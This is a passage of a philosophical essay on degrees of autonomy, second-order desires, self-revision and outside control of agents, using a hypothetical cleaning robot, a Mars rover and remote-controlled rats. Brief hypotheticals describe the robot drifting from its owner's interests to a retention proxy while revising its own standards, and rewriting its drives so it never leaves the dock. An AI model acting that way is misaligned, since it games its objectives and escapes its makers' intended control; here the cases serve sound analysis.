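Boden's dimensions have the advantage of describing how behaviour is controlled, so they can apply to what a person does at a particular time. Boden begins with the writer Studs Terkel's interviews with Americans about their jobs. A spot welder said "I'm a machine", and workers of many kinds said they were robots. The welder had as rich a history and as much power of reflection as anyone, but the job made no use of them. On the production line, the next car determined the welder's next movement, but after work the same person might spend an hour deciding whether to take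 up the trumpet. Boden concludes that working conditions, not any scientific theory of the mind, had damaged these people's autonomy.

Boden's second dimension also seems to apply to the brainwashed woman and her sister, since a cult imposed the first woman's motives from outside. But parents and teachers also imposed many of her sister's motives. It is hard to count the cult's influence as external and the parents' as part of the sister's development unless "self-generated" already means something like "her own".

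### Counting what an agent can want and do

In the 1960s, the psychologist Silvan Tomkins proposed something closer to a measurement by comparing how much freedom people have in their drives and in their affects. He used "drive" only for bodily needs, such as the need for air, and "affect" for emotions, such as excitement. People choose neither, but Tomkins thought they had much less freedom in their drives. Nobody can put off breathing for days or use something else instead of air, but people can wait for excitement and find it in many activities, such as mountaineering or chess.

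Tomkins thought that earlier arguments about the will wrongly assumed that behaviour must be either determined or capricious. Two computers can be equally determined even though one is more complex, can do more, and is in that sense freer. Complexity here means the number of a system's states that can vary independently. It ranges from a system that cannot change at all to one that is completely random.

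The freedom of a system that adjusts its behaviour according to the results is then the complexity of its aims multiplied by how often it achieves them. Suppose a woman has forty independent aims and achieves 60 per cent of them. Her freedom is 40 × 0.6 = 24. If she gives up the twenty hardest aims and achieves 90 per cent of the rest, her freedom falls to 20 × 0.9 = 18. Tomkins would accept this result, because he held that people become freer as their wants and their ability to satisfy them grow together. The Stoic Epictetus taught instead that people become free by getting rid of their desires.

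Because the measure gives every agent a single number, it can rank any two of them, and in principle one could set a cutoff at 10 or 20. But it measures something closer to success than to self-government. A cult that gave the woman sixty new wants and satisfied them all would make her much freer by this measure. The measure also wouldn't help decide who is responsible. A burglar who usually finds the safe empty attains fewer aims than one who usually finds it full, but nobody thinks he is less to blame for breaking in.

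McCarthy (2000) also connects free will with what an agent can achieve, but distinguishes this from what the agent knows it can achieve. A car has no free will, a chess program has a minimal amount because it considers alternative moves, and a human has a lot. The program can bring about many positions, but it knows little about its possibilities as a whole. Human players often consider the whole set. They call a position "cramped" when it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponents. McCarthy suggests that a robot that found it had too few choices might likewise arrange to have more next time. The cleaning robot could do this by learning to leave the bathroom before anyone shuts the door.

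McCarthy's account also covers political freedom. McCarthy says that East Germany denied its citizens choices, though not whatever freedom philosophers hope to find in quantum mechanics. A woman who can now travel wherever she likes has all the options she had behind a closed border and more, so she is clearly freer than before. If one neighbour can afford a boat and another can play the piano, each can do things the other cannot, so we can again only partly compare their freedom.

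### Chadderdon's scale of volition

*Assessing Machine Volition*, by the cognitive scientist Chadderdon, is the most thorough attempt to rank every agent on a single scale. It treats "volition" as roughly a synonym for autonomy. Chadderdon first tries defining volition as the ability to behave differently in similar surroundings. That definition would put thermostats and video game opponents in the same class as people who make plans, so Chadderdon concludes that volition comes in degrees, like being tall or bald. The final definition is the capacity for adaptive decision-making, where "adaptive" means that the decisions help the agent reach its goals.

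The scale has four main levels with thirteen steps between them. Each step after the first has a test question.

| Step | Test question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | None | Rock |
| 0.1 | Does it move or act without an outside push? | Clock |
| 0.2 | Do its surroundings affect what it does? | Running car engine |
| 1.0 | Does it seem to approach or avoid anything? | Thermostat |
| 1.1 | Does it have different goals in different conditions? | Insect |
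| 2.0 | Does it learn new things to approach or avoid? | Simple animal that learns preferences |
| 2.1 | Can it do a task that needs working memory? | Animal that keeps an absent object in mind |
| 2.2 | Can it do a task that needs long-term memory? | Animal that remembers particular events |
| 2.3 | Can it evaluate several actions without performing them? | Animal that finds its way through complex spaces |
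| 3.0 | Does it send social signals and respond to them selectively? | Dog |
| 3.1 | Can it pick things up and move them around? | Chimpanzee |
| 3.2 | Does it use language with syntax? | Human before writing |
| 3.3 | Does it store symbols outside itself? | Human with writing |

An examiner asks the questions in order, stops at the first "no", and places the agent at the last step it passed. Chadderdon works through two cases in the paper's supplementary material. A ghost in the video game Pac-Man chases the player but runs away after the player eats a power pellet, so it passes 1.1. It never learns, so it goes no further. Chimpanzees get much further. They remember where fig trees grow and which routes lead to the fruit. A chimpanzee called Julia was given a series of locked boxes that each contained the key to another. At her first attempt, she chose the key that would eventually lead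 to food, which is evidence that she had worked through the possibilities before acting. Chimpanzees in the wild do not seem to use language with syntax, so they stop at 3.1.

The scale can rank any two agents only because the examiner stops at the first "no" and ignores everything after it. If the examiner asked about the three distinctions above in the order given, the cleaning robot would score 1, the human 3 and the chess program 0, the same as a thermostat. In reverse order, the robot would score 0 and the chess program 2. The order of the questions affects the ranking much as a set of weights would, and it needs a defence just as much.

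Chadderdon's example of a chess program is a case of this kind. A program that searches through possible moves evaluates actions without performing them, which is the ability tested at 2.3. But Chadderdon says one could place chess programs at 0.0, the same level as rocks, because they often sit idle until somebody presses a key. Early chatbots such as ALICE could be placed there too.

The rule also gives bad results for some people. A novelist who is paralysed from the neck down and dictates her books cannot pick things up and move them around, so if the examiner applies the question at 3.1 literally, she stays at 3.0 with the dogs and horses, whatever she writes. An adult who never learned to read or write ranks below one who did. These questions measure what people can do with their hands and their culture, which is closer to independence than to self-government.

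Chadderdon concedes that a single line seems "rather arbitrary" and calls this one of the most legitimate objections to the scale. The order roughly follows an assumed progression from insects through fish, amphibians, reptiles and other mammals to humans who can write, but Chadderdon accepts that many of the abilities probably evolved together. Chadderdon replies that the list would still be useful to engineers who disagreed about the order, because it sets out what they have to build. That is a good reason to keep the thirteen steps as a checklist, but not a reason to rank them.

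### Where could a threshold go?

Franklin's reading, Boden's dimensions and the other graded accounts leave open how much autonomy an agent needs before it is responsible for what it does. McCarthy explicitly leaves out credit and blame. Chadderdon's scale has two thresholds, but they serve other purposes. Volition begins at 1.0, with goals. The "Great Divide" comes at 2.0, with learning, because from that level up, two animals with the same initial wiring can develop different likes and dislikes. A rat that learns to press a lever is past the Great Divide, but no one thinks it deserves blame for pressing the wrong lever.

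Drawing the line for responsibility higher on the same scale does not work either. An agent at 2.3 can consider what would happen before it acts, which seems like the kind of ability blame requires, but a line there would also make dogs responsible, because Chadderdon puts them at 3.0. A line at 3.2, where language begins, excludes dogs, but it also excludes the paralysed novelist and includes a talkative five-year-old.

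A partial order allows a more flexible threshold, which can be a minimum combination of abilities instead of a number. For example, somebody might propose that an agent is responsible only if its drives change with experience and it can inspect them. The adult human passes this test and the cleaning robot fails, and we can tell this without deciding whether the robot is more autonomous overall than the chess program. Several combinations could each be sufficient if different abilities can serve the same function.

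The chess program also passes this test, yet it would be absurd to blame it for anything, most obviously because it has no idea of right and wrong. Adding more of Sloman's distinctions to the test would exclude the program, but only because it has a single top-level goal, not because it lacks a sense of right and wrong. Self-government does not require that sense, so a threshold for responsibility needs at least one condition that is not a degree of autonomy.

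The threshold for blame may not need to be sharp. If the abilities that matter come in degrees, blame can too, and people often do blame a tired or frightened person less. Legal systems still draw sharp lines, such as the age at which a child can stand trial, because courts need a rule they can apply. Lawmakers choose an age that is roughly right in most cases, though nobody supposes that a child's mind changes overnight.

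Moral standing fits these scales even less well. Something has moral standing if others owe it consideration for its own sake. Many people think that this depends on being able to suffer, which none of the scales measures. Chadderdon left awareness out because it is so hard to measure, but suspects that it becomes an integral part of decision-making somewhere above 2.0. A newborn baby would score badly on nearly every account from Franklin's to Tomkins's, because it cannot inspect its drives, compare plans or attain much without help, but its parents still owe it just as much consideration.

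## Does an agent become more autonomous by revising its drives?

Unlike newborn babies, most adults can inspect their drives and sometimes change them. A man with a quick temper may learn to leave the room before he shouts, and after some years he may hardly get angry at all. This suggests an easy solution to the puzzle about built-in drives. Nobody chooses their first drives, but perhaps people can still be autonomous as long as they can assess those drives, keep the ones they approve of and change the rest.

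Approving of a drive and being able to change it are different things, and someone can do the first without the second.

### Wanting a desire to win

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what it is to approve of a drive. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting to smoke or to sleep, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving in order to understand his patients better, but not to act on it, and he may arrange things so that he cannot. A student who would rather work than go out wants her desire to work to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will, and he calls a second-order desire like the student's a second-order volition.

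Frankfurt then imagined three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always loses his struggle against it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should move him. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be someone who acts on the craving. In Frankfurt's sense, all non-human animals and very young children are wantons, and so is the cleaning robot.

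Frankfurt defines free will as the freedom to have whatever will one wants. None of the addicts has this freedom, because none can resist the drug. But Frankfurt says the willing addict still takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. The unwilling addict acts on a desire he does not want to act on, and he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. An agent can therefore make a drive its own without choosing it or being able to change it, which contradicts premise 4 of the puzzle.

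The willing addict is still an odd example of self-government, because he would take the drug even if he stopped approving of it. A woman who enjoys a glass of wine with dinner also approves of her habit, but she would stop if her doctor gave her a good reason. Her ability to revise the habit seems to make her more autonomous than he is, even though both approve of what they do.

### Why should the higher desire count?

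In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) doubted that a desire gains authority from being about another desire. He argued that second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. But he might not care whether this third desire gets its way, which would make him a wanton about his second-order desires. If he needs a third-order desire to take a side, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

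The imaginary chess program rewrites the mechanism behind its subgoals, so one could describe it as wanting to be moved by some subgoals and not others. Frankfurt's definition allows an agent to form such preferences on any grounds. Yet the program seems no closer to governing itself than one that only plays chess.

Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He said that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it just means refusing to ask further questions. If commitment is what ends the regress, a person can commit herself directly to a course of action, and second-order desires become unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the agent feels no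 restlessness or resistance when a motive moves her. Satisfaction stops the regress because it is not another desire. But a prisoner who has given up wanting to leave may feel no restlessness either, and it would be odd to call his resignation self-government.

Watson's account distinguishes valuing from desiring. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She sees nothing at all in favour of doing it, so she has nothing to weigh against her reasons not to. Her values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. Watson thinks she acts freely to the extent that her values determine what she does, and that people are only more or less free in this way.

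An unchosen drive can be part of someone's values. Watson points out that people would feel a loss if they stopped getting hungry and lived on tasteless capsules. They value eating partly because they have an appetite they never chose. But a woman brought up to believe that divorce is always wicked may still dread it after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married, and her dread is then no longer one of her values.

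Values may end the regress of approvals, because they are the standpoint from which a person judges everything else and so arguably don't need approval from anything higher. The philosopher Sarah Buss argued that theories of this kind still face a vicious regress, and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *In Defense of the Platonic Model*, defended Watson's version against her. But people can act against their values without losing control of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who concludes that she has an overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but who cannot recognise herself in doing so. If she keeps the child, she defies her own judgment, yet she hardly resembles the unwilling addict.

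### The regress of revisions

Values have a source even if they need no approval. A lawyer who gives up her ambition to be a judge because she values time with her family is revising one drive by a standard she already had. Strawson argues that because revision relies on existing standards in this way, nobody can be ultimately responsible for how they are.

1. To choose how to be, an agent needs principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values and ideals.
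2. To be truly responsible for the result, she must be truly responsible for having P1.
3. So she must have chosen P1, which she could do only in the light of earlier principles, P2.
4. The same applies to P2, and to whatever came before it, so she would have to complete an infinite series of choices.

No one has completed such a series. If we trace the lawyer's attempts to shape herself back through her life, we reach a first attempt, and heredity, early experience and perhaps chance explain why she made it and how well it went. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves but denies that doing so can make them responsible in the strongest sense, where it would at least be intelligible to call heaven or hell a just reward.

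Strawson considers two ways of stopping the regress. The philosopher Robert Kane holds that when someone is torn between duty and desire, nothing determines the outcome of her effort of will, and that she partly makes herself through such efforts. Strawson asks why a person whose character improves in this way isn't merely lucky. Others say that the self is separate from a person's character and takes that character into account when deciding. Strawson replies that this self must also decide either because of the way it is or by chance, and that the person is no more responsible for the nature of this self than for her character.

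### Three revisions by one agent

A new model of the cleaning robot can show what stays fixed when an agent revises itself. Once a month, it reviews its records and may change one of its settings. It starts with the old model's strongest-drive rule and settings, so its cleaning drive has a strength of 5 and its charging drive takes over once the battery falls below 50 per cent.

At the first review, the robot applies a test its makers supplied, which ranks one setting above another if the robot covers more floor in a week. It finds from the records that it wastes time travelling to the dock with half its battery unused, so it raises its cleaning drive to 7. From then on, it keeps cleaning until the battery falls to 30 per cent.

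At the second review, the robot examines the test itself, which measures how much floor it covers. The easiest way to score well is to keep circling the empty hall, and the owner has been complaining about the kitchen. The makers also supplied a rule for judging such tests, which tells the robot to choose whichever test leads to fewer complaints. The robot therefore starts measuring the dirt it collects instead.

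By the third review, the owner has stopped complaining, but only because she has given up and started sweeping the kitchen herself. Another of the makers' rules favours whichever measure best predicts whether she will keep using the robot. Her sweeping predicts this better than her complaints, so the robot now judges its tests by how often she sweeps.

| Review | What the robot changes | Standard that guides the change |
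|---|---|---|
| First | Strength of cleaning drive, from 5 to 7 | More floor covered in a week |
| Second | Measure of good settings, from floor covered to dirt collected | Fewer complaints |
| Third | Measure of good tests, from complaints to sweeping by the owner | Better prediction of whether the owner keeps using the robot |

The robot has now changed the strength of its cleaning drive and replaced two of its original standards. The last standard and the mechanism that carries out the reviews are still the ones its makers gave it.

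Each review holds one standard fixed while it changes something else, but no standard has to stay fixed in every review. At a fourth review, the robot could judge the rule about continued use by how much dirt the robot collects, and drop the rule if it led to dirtier floors. The robot could then revise each standard in light of the others, and over many reviews it could replace them all, though not all at once.

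Sloman's *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008) describes software with a similar ring. Catriona Kennedy built a system to detect intruders in a computer, in which several monitors watch the main system and one another, so no monitor is at the top. When a monitor detects an anomaly, even in its own behaviour, it can restore the original code. Kennedy's ring therefore works against revision, and an agent could use the same arrangement to keep its drives unchanged.

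A ring makes every standard open to criticism, but it does not refute Strawson, because the robot still did not choose its starting settings. Even if it eventually replaced all of them, its current settings would still derive from the original ones, and a different start might have led to different settings.

### The right kind of revision

Whether it matters that an agent didn't choose its first values depends on what it would gain by choosing them. Klemick asks us to imagine a self that chooses all its values without having any to begin with. Such a self would have no basis for preferring one value to another, and no tendency to choose well. Klemick quotes the philosopher R. E. Hobart's remark that if we praised somebody for making his own fine original character, we would be crediting him with a still earlier character. Klemick thinks people do better to shape themselves gradually, through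 particular actions and among other people. He concedes, though, that it might seem attractive to start with only the moral reasons that bind every rational agent, if there are any.

Strawson can reply that deserving heaven or hell can still depend on a condition that is impossible to meet, even if nobody would enjoy meeting it. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, answers that our ordinary ideas about responsibility partly support the demand for self-creation and partly contradict it. For example, people may blame a cruel man even though they know he had a cruel upbringing, then blame him less when they hear the details.

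The case against requiring a first unconditioned choice is stronger for autonomy than for desert. A country can govern itself under a constitution that none of its living citizens wrote, provided they can amend it, even though they use its existing rules to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of being able to speak for oneself, from an ideal that perhaps nobody achieves. Basic autonomy helps to determine whose choices others may override for their own good, so any plausible account has to grant it to most adults, but requiring a first unconditioned choice would deny it to everyone.

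If an agent need not choose its starting drives, how it gets from them to its present drives may matter more. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, distinguishes two responses to the regress of higher-order desires. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, concern how a person's attitudes fit together, while procedural accounts add conditions on how she forms them. On one procedural account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an autonomous agent can evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and adjust them accordingly.

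Suppose the man with the quick temper becomes gentle because he notices that he frightens his children. Another man becomes just as gentle after a blow to the head. Only the first man's change depended on his reasons. If he had found that the dog was frightening the children, he might have stayed quick-tempered and moved the dog, whereas the blow would have had the same effect whatever the second man believed. We can therefore distinguish the two changes by asking whether each would still have happened if the man's beliefs had been different. This test doesn't use the notion of autonomy, but it may miss manipulation that works through the victim's own reasoning.

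Procedural accounts still have to explain how reasoning from old values can produce a new one. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) turns Strawson's argument into a dilemma. If a new value follows from values the agent already has, she is only working out who she already was, and if it doesn't, she did not bring it about herself. Callard adds that endorsement does not solve the problem, because a woman may conclude that, as a feminist, she ought to care less about her appearance and still care just as much.

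Callard's solution is aspiration, in which someone works towards a value that she doesn't yet fully grasp. For example, a man who is learning to love opera buys tickets, gets bored, reads about what he missed and goes again, trying to hear what an opera lover would hear. Callard holds that the standard for his efforts belongs to the person he is trying to become, so his new love is not just a consequence of his old tastes. She allows that ordinary causes in his earlier self may have started him off. Her account explains how a new value can be his own work, but it doesn't remove the causal history that Strawson describes. Aspiration also doesn't guarantee self-government, since a recruit to a cult may try just as hard to see the world as its most devoted members do.

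An agent becomes more autonomous by being able to revise a drive when there is reason to. How often it does so matters much less. A woman who has never reconsidered her love for her daughter is no less autonomous than a man who reconsiders his friendships every week.

### Motives that serve nothing higher

In the examples so far, an agent judges each goal or drive by something above it, as the robot did at its reviews. Franklin's forest is also a hierarchy, with a few drives at the roots and every goal serving one of them. Sloman (2009) explains the origin of motives differently in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*.

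In reward-based motivation, an agent wants something because it expects a reward, such as pleasure, relief or a higher score. In architecture-based motivation, a mechanism in the agent creates a motive when certain conditions arise, and the agent need not expect a reward for satisfying it. The mechanism works rather like the reflex that makes us blink when a speck of dust comes near the eye. Unlike a blink, though, a motive may require planning and may conflict with the agent's other motives.

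For example, a toddler sees a gap in the back of a chair and wants to push a spoon through it. She does this twenty times, then tries a shoe, which doesn't fit. She is learning about sizes and shapes, and evolution may have preserved the mechanism because it led children to learn these things. But that benefit explains only why the mechanism exists. It isn't her reason for wanting to push the spoon through, because she has no aim of learning about shapes.

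The toddler may enjoy pushing the spoon through the gap, and a defender of reward-based motivation can call that enjoyment her reward. But enjoying it does not show that she wanted to do it for the enjoyment. If every motive counts as the pursuit of an inner reward simply because the agent acts on it, the theory becomes true by definition. Klemick reports that the philosopher Carl Ginet makes the same objection to the claim that people always act on their strongest motive, when "strongest" just means the motive that prevails.

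There is also reason to think rewards cannot be the source of all motives. On Franklin's account, nothing rewards an agent unless it already has a drive that the reward satisfies. If every want depended on a further reward, the agent would have to want that reward too, and the chain would never end. So some wants must come from the way the agent works. There could be a few such sources, as in Franklin's forest, or hundreds.

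Sloman's contrast affects premise 2 of the puzzle, that all of an agent's aims come from its drives. The toddler's motive does come from a built-in mechanism, so the premise holds if "come from" means "arise from", but not if it means that every aim serves a more basic aim. She doesn't want the spoon as a means to anything else, and her motive isn't an instance of a general purpose.

This makes revision harder than it was for the robot. An agent can test a subgoal by asking whether it serves the goal above it, but that test doesn't apply to a motive with no goal above it. Suppose a man wants to straighten every crooked picture he passes. Learning that this brings him no benefit wouldn't show that the desire is a mistake, because he never had it for the benefit. He can still ask whether it is worth acting on, given everything else he cares about. Watson's distinction between valuing and desiring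 suits such motives better than Franklin's trees do, because it lets a person judge a desire without first knowing what it is for.

It may even be unclear what there is to revise. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) argue that psychologists should stop treating motivation as a single thing that causes a wide range of behaviour. They think motivation emerges from underlying mental computations, and that people infer it from regularities in what they feel and do. If they are right, a lawyer who resolves to give up her ambition may not have a single ambition drive to turn down. She may have to change dozens of smaller things, such as how she reacts to a rival's promotion and what she reads on Sundays. The robot's cleaning drive, a single number that it can raise from 5 to 7, would then be a poor model of a human motive.

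### Could an agent rewrite everything?

Sloman's 2008 paper describes a software toolkit that allows much more drastic revision. The rules that run an agent are stored in memories that the agent can change, so Sloman thinks a working system could in principle "grow its own architecture". Suppose the cleaning robot ran on such rules and could rewrite all its drives, standards and motive generators.

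If an agent rewrote all its drives at once, it would have nothing left to guide its choice of new ones. It could only pick them at random or copy them from somewhere, and neither would make them more its own. Watson argues similarly that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values, so rejecting them all would mean giving up her identity as an agent.

Rewriting one thing at a time avoids this problem but creates another, because whichever drive is strongest at the moment could control what gets rewritten. When the robot's battery is at 20 per cent, its charging drive has a strength of 8 and its cleaning drive has a strength of 7. The robot could set its cleaning drive to zero, so that nothing would ever draw it away from the dock again. Even with a full battery, the robot would then have no motive to reverse the change. Similarly, a woman who could edit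 her feelings might delete her affection for her brother during an argument and have no wish to restore it the next morning.

People can't do this, which probably helps them govern themselves. The woman's affection outlasts her anger, so it can still influence what she does next week. An agent that could edit itself freely might therefore benefit from limiting that power. If it made every change wait a month, for instance, it would revise its drives more slowly, but a passing drive would be less likely to determine its future.

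Whether some drives should be beyond revision is more controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts that stress reasoning often require a capacity for self-transformation, so that an agent can change her mind when she discovers good reason to. Strict coherentists disagree, because they think someone can act autonomously from a desire so central to her identity that she could not even will to resist it. A father who could never bring himself to abandon his child seems to support their view, since he would hardly govern himself better if he could. But a man who could never stop hating his neighbours would have a drive just as central and fixed, and many people would call him a prisoner of it. Perhaps they are judging that love is better than hatred rather than that the father is more autonomous.

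An agent can have a stable self without a permanent core. A woman of seventy may have few of the drives and values she had at seventeen. If she made most of the changes for reasons she had at the time, she can still have governed her own life. The speed of change matters more than the total amount. Raising a child or learning the cello takes years, and someone who replaced her deepest concerns every month could start such projects but would have no reason to finish them.

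## What if someone else controls the drives while the agent acts?

A woman who could edit her own feelings would have more to fear if somebody else could edit them while she was making up her mind. The cleaning robot's makers set its drives before it left the factory and haven't interfered since. But someone who intervenes while an agent is acting can see what it is about to do and change the outcome.

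### Four kinds of outside control

A rover on Mars might have drives to collect rock samples, keep its battery charged and stay off steep ground. It acts on whichever drive is strongest. An operator on Earth could control it by commanding each movement, assigning it goals, changing the strength of its drives, or supplying its reward signal.

If the operator commands each movement, such as telling the rover to turn twenty degrees left and drive forward one metre, the rover does not decide where it goes. It still has its drives, but they have no effect on the wheels.

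If the operator assigns a goal, such as collecting a sample from a certain ridge, the rover can choose its route and when to stop and charge. Under Luck and d'Inverno's rules for passing goals between agents, it could also refuse the goal, but a rover that accepts every goal chooses only how to achieve it.

Changing the strength of a drive is less direct. Suppose the sampling drive has a strength of 5, and at the edge of a crater the drive to stay off steep ground rises to 6, so the rover stays on the rim. The operator then raises the sampling drive to 8, and the rover goes down into the crater, though nobody ordered it to. It still chooses which rocks to sample, and it leaves to recharge once its charging drive passes 8.

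A reward signal works only on a rover that can learn. Whenever the operator sends the signal, the rover becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. The rover decides what to try, so the operator has to wait until it happens to move towards the crater, reward that, and then wait for it to move a little closer.

| What the operator controls | What the rover still decides | What happens if the radio link fails |
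|---|---|---|
| Each movement | Nothing about where it goes | The rover goes back to acting on its own drives |
| Goals | Route, timing and method | It finishes the assigned goal, then forms its own |
| Strength of drives | Which goals to form and how to achieve them | It carries on with the altered drives |
| Reward signal | Which actions to try | It carries on with what it has learned, at least for a while |

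An operator who changes the rover's drives leaves it more decisions than one who commands each movement, but also changes the rover more deeply. A rover commanded into craters avoids them again once the commands stop, but one whose drives were changed to make it enter craters keeps doing so. Similarly, if someone grabs a man's hand and forces it to sign a contract, he can still object. If someone instead makes him want to sign, he moves his own hand and no longer has any objection, so he keeps his independence but loses some of his self-government.

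Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo write that even a remotely controlled robot such as a Mars explorer can count as an autonomous agent in the broadest engineering use of the term. They cite a page of Franklin's *Artificial Minds* as an example, but that passage is about designing top-level goals into such a rover. A rover with its own goals differs from a remotely controlled one because it has something to do when nobody is steering it. They also quote a stricter principle from the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer, that autonomous agents must function "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction". By that standard, the rover would be less than autonomous if an operator adjusted its sampling drive during the mission, but not if an engineer chose the same setting before launch.

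### The remote-controlled rats

Researchers have done something like this to animals. Talwar, Xu and colleagues trained rats by stimulating their brains and then guided them from a distance (*Rat navigation guided by remote control*, 2002). Four members of the team described the method at length in a patent application (Chapin, Talwar and colleagues, *Method and Apparatus for Guiding Movement of a Freely Roaming Animal*, 2003).

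The team implanted electrodes at three sites in the brain of each of five rats, according to Science News' *Rescue Rat*. One site was the medial forebrain bundle, part of the brain's reward system. The other two were the areas of the left and right cortex that process touch from the whiskers. Each rat wore a 28-gram backpack containing a radio receiver and a small processor. When an operator up to 500 metres away pressed one of three laptop keys, the backpack sent a burst of current, typically ten pulses in a tenth of a second, to the matching site.

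Training took ten sessions. In a figure-of-eight maze, the rats learned that they would get reward pulses if they ran forward and turned correctly when they felt a touch on one side of the face. Chapin and colleagues write that the rats turned away from the touch, as if from a wall, but Science News reported that they turned towards it.

The researchers then moved the rats to open ground, where all of them ran forward and turned immediately on cue. They averaged 0.3 metres a second and kept going for up to an hour, the limit of the test. The operator guided them through pipes, along ledges, up trees, over piles of collapsed concrete and even across brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid.

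The reward pulses reinforced what a rat had just done and also spurred it to keep going, so the operator could use them as a signal to move forward. On one course, a rat climbed a ladder, crossed a narrow ledge, went down some steps, passed through a hoop and descended a 70-degree ramp. The rat needed more pulses for harder obstacles, and it went down the ramp only after two rounds of dense stimulation.

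### Steered or persuaded?

Talwar told a reporter that the rats "work for pleasure" and are not zombies, because "they work with their instincts". The report, innovations-report's *Here come the Ratbots*, gives some evidence for this. Even continuous stimulation of the reward site could not overcome a rat's fear of jumping from a dangerous height, and rats needed more reward to climb a ladder than to cross a flat floor. Neither would have been true if the operator had been controlling the rats' legs. Something in the rat seems to have weighed the reward against the difficulty.

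This is closer to bribery than to persuasion. Someone who persuades a climber to go down a steep path gives her a reason she can assess, such as that the path is dry. The pulses carried no information about the ramp. They also made the rat want to go on, while a bribe doesn't usually make an official greedier. Chapin and colleagues note that rats hardly tire of such stimulation, whereas a hungry rat eventually has enough food.

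In terms of the rover, the operator used three kinds of control at once. Touches on the whiskers worked as commands, which the rat had learned to follow for a reward. Pulses to the medial forebrain bundle were a reward signal and also temporarily strengthened a drive. The operator decided where the rat went, while the rat decided where to put its feet and perhaps whether an obstacle was worth the effort.

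Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, in *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, think that remote-controlled rodents lose more than free will. Normally, an animal's bodily needs lead to its movements, as when a hungry rat looks for food. In these experiments, the experimenter produces the movement, which then creates a need, because climbing uses up energy. Since nothing in the rat's own make-up would have led it to behave this way, they argue, it is very unlikely ever to understand what it is doing. They compare the rat to a patient with alien hand syndrome, whose arm moves without her willing it and who watches the arm as any other observer would.

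The comparison with an alien hand suits experiments in which stimulation produces a movement directly. Nasuto and colleagues mention one technique that makes animals move by stimulating selected neurons, without any training. The comparison fits Talwar's rats less well, because they turned on the basis of something they had learned and something they wanted. They also needed a larger reward before they would climb a ladder, whereas an alien hand's movements don't depend on reward.

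A weaker version of their argument still holds. Food and other useful things normally activate an animal's reward system, so an animal that pursues what activates it will usually meet its needs. The operator broke that connection. The rats followed a drive of their own, but it was responding to something that did them no good, as the cleaning robot's drive would if someone held a picture of crumbs in front of its camera.

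Nasuto and colleagues make an exception for commands that happen to match what the animal would naturally do at that moment. If the operator sends a thirsty rat to water, the rat does what it needs to do, but the operator still controls whether it can do so again tomorrow.

Later experiments separate the kinds of control that Talwar's team combined. For *Rattractor* (2023), Sudo, Fujiwara and colleagues implanted electrodes in the reward systems of nine rats and put them in an open field. A camera tracked each rat, and a circuit stimulated its brain to keep it within an unmarked area, which the researchers call a virtual cage, without walls or commands to turn. *A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot* (2025) describes steering rats by stimulating the nigrostriatal pathway, a tract that helps to control movement. The researchers wanted an alternative to touches and rewards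 because training takes a lot of work and the learned responses gradually disappear once the experiments end. This fading is further evidence that Talwar's rats were acting on something they had learned. A rat plays a much smaller part in the decision to turn when current in a movement pathway causes the turn.

### Pereboom's four cases

We can't ask a rat whether it approves of what it is doing, but the philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines a controlled person who does approve. He uses this case to argue against compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. His is the best-known manipulation argument, a type of argument that compares an agent whose motives someone secretly set with an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.

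In each of Pereboom's four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, no irresistible desire drives him, and he endorses the desire he acts on, as Frankfurt requires. He would act differently if he had good enough reasons, and he can generally control his behaviour in the light of moral reasons. The cases differ only in how he came to reason as he does.

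1. Controlled Plum: neuroscientists manipulate his brain by remote control.
2. Programmed Plum: neuroscientists created him and programmed him at the start to reason selfishly much of the time, but they cannot control him now.
3. Trained Plum: his family and community made him equally selfish by strict training, when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Ordinary Plum: he had a normal upbringing and is equally selfish, in a world where determinism is true.

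Pereboom has changed the details of the first case. In the 2001 version, which McKenna summarises in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, the neuroscientists produce every one of Plum's mental states, moment by moment. In a later version, quoted by De Marco and Cyr in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), they press a button just before he starts thinking about his situation. Pressing it makes his reasoning so selfish that he is certain to decide to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done. The earlier version is like commanding each of the rover's movements, except that the commands go to Plum's thoughts. The later version is like turning up the rover's sampling drive at the edge of the crater.

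The argument then has two premises.

1. Controlled Plum does not act freely and is not responsible for the killing.
2. No difference between neighbouring cases could explain why Plum would be responsible in one and not in the next.
3. So ordinary Plum is not responsible either.

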